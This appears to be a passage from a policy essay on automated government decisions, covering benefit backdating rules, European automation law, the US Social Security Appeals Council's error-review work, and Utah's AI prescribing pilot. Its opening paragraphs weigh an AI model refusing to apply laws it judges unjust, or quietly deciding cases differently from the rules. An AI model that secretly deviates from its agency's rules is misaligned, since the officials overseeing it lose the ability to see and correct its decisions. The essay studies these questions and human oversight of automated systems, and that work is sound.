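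Reporting is least satisfactory when the government is unjust. A model that administered apartheid and sent thoughtful reports to the ministers responsible would be helping them. But if developers let models set aside laws the models consider unjust, the models could do so in democracies too, and could be wrong about which laws are unjust. Refusing to take part seems safer than secretly deciding cases differently, because people can see a refusal and argue about it. Refusal would still give a model considerable power if most of a state's offices ran on it.

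### Proposing a different rule

A model can also suggest a new rule while still following the old one. From a year of late claims, it might give DWP a count of the people who lost money because they were ill for longer than the limit covers. It could draft an amendment that extended the limit when medical evidence covered the whole delay, and estimate the cost. Doris would still not get her 18 days until ministers changed the regulation.

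Proposing a change to a rule is more like the Israeli social workers' campaigns than the Boston housing staff's practice of hiding vacancies. Officials who receive a proposal can ask for other evidence, consult claimants or reject it. If a model deviates from the rule instead, they can't reject what it has done unless they discover it.

A model that only proposes rule changes can still shape the result, because it selects which cases to count and which wording to put forward, and a busy official may accept both. If the agency's software adopts a suggestion unless somebody objects within a week, the model is in practice making rules. Proposing a change therefore differs from deviating from a rule only if a person with authority makes a real decision before the change applies to anyone.

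### When an update changes decisions

An agency's decisions can also change because a developer has replaced the model. One version might accept that the man who claimed Universal Credit late because he had never heard of it could not reasonably have been expected to claim sooner, and the next version might refuse him. The regulation and DWP's instructions would be the same, and neither the claimant nor the caseworker would have reason to suspect a change.

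A model update could change overnight how every new claim is treated, without a memo, because of a decision at a private company that may never have considered benefit claims. By contrast, when judges changed the official reading of regulation 26 in 2022, DWP told its staff which days the new reading applied to. When a group of officials retires, their habits disappear gradually.

OpenAI's Model Spec shows how such defaults change. Since the October 2026 revision, users can explicitly override the principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, which they could not do before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but cites an assessment from Claude Opus, a rival company's AI model, that it made no practical difference. For an agency, a side effect might be a change to someone's housing payments caused by correcting a claim date.

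OpenAI announced that change and published a list of revisions. An agency could not tell from the list how its decisions would shift, because the models do not fully follow the document. To find out, it would have to run the old and new models on the same case files and compare the results.

The overall approval rate is not enough to show whether a new model decides claims the same way as the old one. Suppose each model approves 300 of 1,000 late claims, but the new one refuses 40 that the old one approved and approves 40 that the old one refused. The rate stays at 30 percent, but 80 people get a different answer. The agency would have to read those 80 files to find out whether the new model had corrected mistakes or applied a different standard of what is reasonable.

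The agency could avoid the problem for a while by keeping the old model, but it would also keep that model's mistakes, and developers eventually withdraw old versions. If the new model's reading is better, the agency can adopt it openly, with a date and an explanation, as DWP did after the 2022 ruling.

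## How can an automated agency keep revising its rules?

An automated agency can keep revising its rules if it looks for cases that its rules fit badly and someone has a duty to act on what it finds. European laws on automated decisions seldom require this. Most protect the person affected by giving them access to a human official, who often has to apply the same rule as the software. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) went further when its reviewers coded the errors in thousands of disability decisions and used the results to find unclear policies.

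### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. The wording, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, covers two kinds of discretion. *Ermessen* is a choice about what to do once a case meets the legal conditions, and *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether it meets them. For example, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows public broadcasters to issue broadcasting fee notices automatically, again only if no discretion is involved.

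Section 35a protects only the discretion that the law grants officials, not the discretion they take for themselves. The limit on backdating Universal Credit leaves an official no choice, so a computer could apply it alone under the German test. Yet Doris, who was too ill to claim on time, loses 18 days of benefit because the limit is rigid. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a German state parliament, combined the wording of section 35a with a duty, also found in federal law, to consider facts about the individual case that the automated procedure would miss. Under that duty, an agency would have to read Doris's letter, but it could not pay her more than the limit allowed.

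Denmark encourages legislators to write rules that computers can apply. Since July 2018 its ministries have had to check whether new laws are "digital-ready", which includes having simple rules, using the same concepts as other laws and allowing automated processing. The policy leaves room for professional judgement where a subject needs it. But a drafter who wants automation has a reason to replace a phrase like "could not reasonably have been expected" with something a database can check, such as a hospital stay of at least seven days. If a German legislature did the same, section 35a would no longer prevent full automation. The Danish policy makes rule-makers think about how a law will work, but they do so before anyone has applied it to a real case.

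Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies can rely on the last exception, so Article 22 does not stop a government from automating benefit decisions.

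Britain has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps stricter limits for sensitive data such as medical evidence. If software refused Doris her 18 days, she could ask for an official to look at the case. The official would find the same limit in regulation 26 and refuse her again. The department might learn something from her complaint if staff counted such requests, but her right to human intervention does not require them to.

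The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build AI systems as well as the agencies that use them. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, guard against trusting it too readily, and disregard or reverse it. High-risk systems include those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The requirement was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 without changing its content. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

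Even then, the Act will probably not cover many rule-coded systems, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. Agencies that do use high-risk AI will have to monitor it and tell the supplier about risks. That information goes to people who can repair the software, but they can seldom amend the benefit rules.

A hardship clause can serve both purposes. After the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch parliament added one to benefits law that lets the authorities depart from a rule when its effect would be seriously unfair. Dutch tax law has a much older clause that lets the finance minister grant relief in single cases or in groups of cases, and relief for a whole group is close to a new rule. But an agency can also grant hundreds of separate exceptions without reviewing them together. The clause then helps only the people who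 ask, and the rule stays the same for everyone else. In an automated system, someone also has to notice the hardship before anyone can use the clause.

### The Social Security Appeals Council

SSA pays disability benefits to people whose health prevents them from doing substantial work. Someone whose claim fails can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge within the agency. The next step is the Appeals Council, which can correct the judge's decision or send the case back (a remand). After that, the claimant can sue in federal court. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the Council began to learn from these cases. Ray was a senior member of the Council and played a central part in the work, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

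Council members had known for years which mistakes kept recurring. The most common reasons for remands barely changed, so sending cases back one at a time was evidently not improving the judges' work. But the members had only their impressions, which they could not use to get policies changed. In 1987 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, urged the Council to focus less on individual cases and more on advising policymakers. SSA did not do this at the time, and from 1995 it lent some of the Council's staff to help clear a backlog of hearings. *Disability Programs*, a 2007 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, still found that SSA's data on court remands were incomplete and poorly managed.

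SSA had also resisted learning from the courts. It declined to apply some appeal court rulings to other claimants, arguing that the law required a uniform national programme. Judges responded by allowing class actions that forced the agency to decide many claims again. SSA eventually published a regulation explaining how it would follow such rulings.

#### Turning errors into data

In March 2008 the Council began recording its reviews as structured data. Some members had mapped the agency's policies as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. The review software contained more than 500 questions, and reviewers answered those that applied to the case. The questions were meant to check whether the judge had considered the right issues in the right order, not to dictate a conclusion, since many of the steps require judgement. By 2012 the Council had identified 170 types of error.

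The remedy for an error depended on how many judges made it. If one judge kept making a mistake that colleagues avoided, the Council could send that judge a training module on the point. If nearly all judges struggled with the same policy, the policy itself was probably unclear. The Council found such policies with heat maps, which are grids of figures coloured to make clusters stand out, and reported them to the people who drafted policy.

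Some of this work contributed to new rules. SSA asked the Administrative Conference to study several problems, many of which the Council had found in its data. One was a rule that could give controlling weight to the opinion of a claimant's own doctor. The Conference recommended a more flexible test, and SSA adopted one for claims filed from March 2017. Claimants had often won remands under the old rule, so the change also made refusals easier to defend in court. An agency that revises the rules that cause it the most trouble may help itself without making its decisions fairer.

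#### Reviewing decisions that nobody appealed

People who win a claim rarely appeal, and many who lose don't either. So in fiscal year 2011 the Council started a Division of Quality to review random samples of decisions that nobody had appealed. The division checked about 3,500 to 7,100 cases a year, enough for reliable figures on each region.

By 2015 the division had mostly reviewed awards and only hoped to add refusals, so it was looking for people SSA had wrongly paid before those it had wrongly turned away. Someone like Doris, who might give up after a refusal, would not have been in the sample.

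A random review of refusals would reach such people. The agency in the earlier example decides 10,000 cases a year, of which 200 are misfits. If it reviewed 500 cases at random, it could expect to find about 10 misfits, including people who would never have appealed. But a sample easily misses rare problems. If a rule fails only five people a year, a review of 500 cases has a 77 percent chance of missing all of them.

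#### Did decisions improve?

The table gives Ray and Lubbers's figures by fiscal year, in percent.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council cases in which it granted a review | 24.9 | 24.4 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Appealable Council decisions taken to court | 16.2 | 15.1 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Court remands compared with new court cases | 49.5 | 43.7 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 47.4 |

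Ray and Lubbers consider the results impressive. They also quote SSA's inspector general, who found quality problems in 66 percent of the judges' decisions examined for 2010 and 28 percent of those for 2013.

The Council's own figures are harder to interpret. It granted fewer reviews, perhaps because judges were making fewer mistakes. But hurried reviewers would also let more decisions stand, and the number of requests handled per employee rose from about 100 a year in 2011 to 146 in 2013. Court remands provide an outside check. The remand rate fell for three years and then returned almost to its starting point in 2014, although Ray and Lubbers write that court remands declined. The rate compares remands with new cases filed in the same year, so timing may explain part of the jump.

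Reviewers use the Council's method to check whether a decision complied with policy, so an automated agency would have to adapt it. A refusal of Doris's 18 days would pass, since the limit is clear and the official would have applied it correctly. Reviewers would also need to ask whether a correct decision seemed to defeat the purpose of the rule.

Comparing judges with one another would not work either, since a single program would make every decision. The agency could instead ask several officials to decide the same sample of files independently, then look at where they differed from the software and from each other.

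### Recording overrides and publishing exceptions

When software only recommends decisions, the agency can ask officials for a reason whenever they override a recommendation. If the agency stores these reasons with the facts of each case, staff can group similar overrides and see where the rule may be failing.

Stephen Goldsmith, a professor of urban policy, expects AI to make such patterns much easier to find. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, he gives the example of an inspector who consistently issues warnings where colleagues issue fines. Supervisors could once check only a small sample of cases, but AI lets them compare whole teams. The lenient inspector may be doing favours, or may work in an area where the rule makes little sense. If supervisors treat every unusual official as a discipline problem, officials will learn to agree with the software, and the agency will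 lose information about where its rules don't work.

Goldsmith therefore warns that oversight must not become surveillance. In 2013 the Administrative Conference advised SSA to use neutral, published criteria when selecting unappealed decisions for extra review, and not to use a decision's selection to evaluate or discipline the judge.

Override records also omit officials who had doubts but followed the recommendation. Goldsmith and Yang's *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) points out that the monitoring system in Jorna and Wagenaar's Dutch research recorded officials' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. An agency could fill part of this gap by letting officials mark a case as "rule followed, result seems wrong". They could then report a problem without breaking the rule, which might appeal to officials who would never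 enter a false claim date.

If the agency published its exceptions in a register, claimants, journalists and legislators could see the patterns too. The Social Security Administration already publishes something similar. Its dataset *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC on Remands of RRs* lists the most common reasons the Appeals Council sends cases back. It is updated every year and goes back to fiscal year 2010.

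A list of reasons alone puts little pressure on an agency. The Council's own members watched the same reasons recur for years, so a register would be more useful if it also recorded what the agency did about each one. It should include refused requests too, because the court in *Nicholas v. INS* dismissed the evidence for covering only approvals. Some exceptions are so unusual that neighbours could identify the person if the register were published.

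### Making the agency reconsider

An agency can collect all this information and still do nothing, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. One remedy is to require agencies by law to reconsider a rule after a set number of similar overrides.

Suppose the threshold is 25 similar overrides in a year. In the earlier example, officials deviated from the rule in 60 cases a year but recorded a reason in only 12, so the duty would never apply. If the software required a reason every time, the agency would reach 25 in five months, assuming all 60 overrides were classed as similar. But if staff divided them equally among illness, caring duties and lost post, each group would have only 20, below the threshold. Whoever sorts the overrides therefore has considerable power over whether the agency must act, which is a reason to give that job to an ombudsman or another outsider.

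Requiring a fixed number of overrides to trigger a review also favours common problems. If officials overrode the software for five of the six claimants who had been in a coma, that might be too few to trigger a review, even though the software had failed in most of these cases. The law could use a percentage for small groups, but more reviews would then turn out to be unnecessary.

SSA's "focused reviews" come fairly close to this design. When an anomaly appears in the data, a board of senior officials can have a team of lawyers study 60 or more cases and report its findings. The reviews don't normally change anyone's benefits. This lets the team concentrate on learning, but it also means that people normally get no remedy when the team finds that SSA treated them wrongly. The board also chooses which anomalies to study, so it can put off an awkward one indefinitely.

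An expiry date would make an agency review a rule even if nobody had noticed a problem. The coded version of the rule would lapse on a fixed day unless the agency renewed it and published its reasons. For example, an expiry date on the backdating limit in the Universal Credit software would have made the department explain every few years why the limit should continue.

Busy officials may renew such code without much thought, and legislators can move a date that becomes inconvenient. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI by 16 months, shortly before they were due to apply. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the reform containing this delay was mostly cosmetic and only bought time. A vague deadline is even weaker. In 1987 the Administrative Conference proposed that Congress and SSA set a number of years after which they would seriously consider abolishing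 the Appeals Council if it had not improved. The Council survived, even though it took about two decades to start the kind of quality work the Conference had recommended.

The agency also needs to decide what happens if the date passes without a renewal. If the code stopped running, people might not get paid. Sending the affected cases to officials would be safer, and the cost of their time would give managers a reason to finish the review before the deadline.

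### Putting frontline staff in the design team

Frontline staff can tell programmers about awkward cases before the software handles any. SSA's administrative law judges guided the development of the "electronic bench book", a program that takes a judge through the policies relevant to a case. Two judges at a time also served on rotation in the Division of Quality, so people who held hearings helped assess the decisions.

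There is little evidence on how much difference this makes. Preliminary figures suggested that a related program made the first decisions on disability claims more consistent, but Ray and Lubbers don't separate the effect of staff involvement from that of the software.

Staff know most about the cases that reach their desks. A welfare adviser might have noticed sooner than a caseworker who saw only completed claims that the Universal Credit form had no question about the start date. Designers could therefore involve advisers and claimants as well as staff. Frontline knowledge will also go out of date once software handles most files, because fewer officials will deal with ordinary claimants. Rotating staff regularly between casework and the design team would slow that loss, if the agency had kept enough casework for them to do.

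### When reviewers stop disagreeing

Random review and override records are useful only if people sometimes disagree with the software. As a system proves reliable, its managers have good reasons to check it less, and the remaining reviewers may come to expect it to be right.

#### The Utah prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot resembles a frontline deviation from the rules, but one organised by the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for the company for 12 months, without endorsing its technology. In a letter about an earlier pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) explains that such waivers let the state gather data and report to the legislature, whereas most frontline deviations are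 never reported to it.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan for reducing physician review:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
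| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95 percent agreement with the physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval.

The first pilot, which let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, had a simpler schedule. Physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10 percent of later ones, chosen at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that the board urged officials to close that pilot. The state replied that it examines each company's safety plan thoroughly and consults practising specialists.

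Reducing review is reasonable if the early results are good, since acne is a low-risk condition and physicians' time is expensive. But the state will learn less in the last stage. Suppose physicians would disagree with 5 percent of 1,000 prescriptions a month. Reviewing all of them would reveal 50 disagreements, while a 10 percent sample would reveal about five, which may be too few to show that the AI does worse for one group of patients. The extra reviews of side effects and escalations will catch some of the rest, but a cream that doesn't work may cause neither a side effect nor an escalation.

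Each disagreement also makes it harder for the company to reach the 95 percent target. The agreement rate would be easier to trust if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's proposal, because people who are asked to approve an answer may accept one they would not have chosen. The state could also require full review to resume whenever the company replaces its model.

#### How often people override software

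Low override rates are common enough to be a serious problem. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The clerks had little time for each person, and some may have worried about having to justify a change to a supervisor. An agency can learn almost nothing from such a low rate, because it could mean either that the software is excellent or that the clerks have stopped checking.

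People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched for tools in images that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Reviewing a benefit claim is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 200 correct files in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

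Officials can do better when they know something the software doesn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect see a risk score for each family. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the caller and could look at the records. A reviewer who sees only the data the software used is much less likely to notice an error.

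Outside pressure can also raise the rate. The Appeals Council intervened on 8.6 percent of requests in 1983 and on as many as 47.6 percent in 1990, a period when federal courts were demanding fuller reasons for refusals. The reviewers were probably applying a stricter standard, since judges' decisions are very unlikely to have worsened that much in seven years.

It also helps if the software's output has no effect until a person acts on it. Goldsmith and Yang describe SALER, a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that flags possible irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants treat each alert as a starting point and decide what it means. They cannot approve the software's conclusion by doing nothing, as a clerk can when a recommendation takes effect automatically.

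#### Testing the reviewers

An agency can give its reviewers files with known errors to find out whether they are still paying attention. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see.

Suppose an agency mixes 20 test files with planted errors into 1,000 ordinary cases, and reviewers disagree with the software in five of the ordinary cases. If they catch 18 of the 20 planted errors, they are finding about 90 percent of errors, and the ordinary cases probably contained five or six. If they catch only 4, the same five disagreements suggest that the ordinary cases contained about 25 errors and reviewers missed about 20. The override rate is the same in both situations, so the agency can tell them apart only by using the test files. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

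Test files can contain only problems that someone has already thought of. To find new ones, reviewers need time to read what claimants wrote, and they should decide at least some cases before seeing the software's answer. In Doris's case, they would first read that she had been ill for seven weeks, and then learn that the software had refused 18 days of her claim. They would still have to apply the limit, but they might record that it had worked against someone the exception was meant to help.
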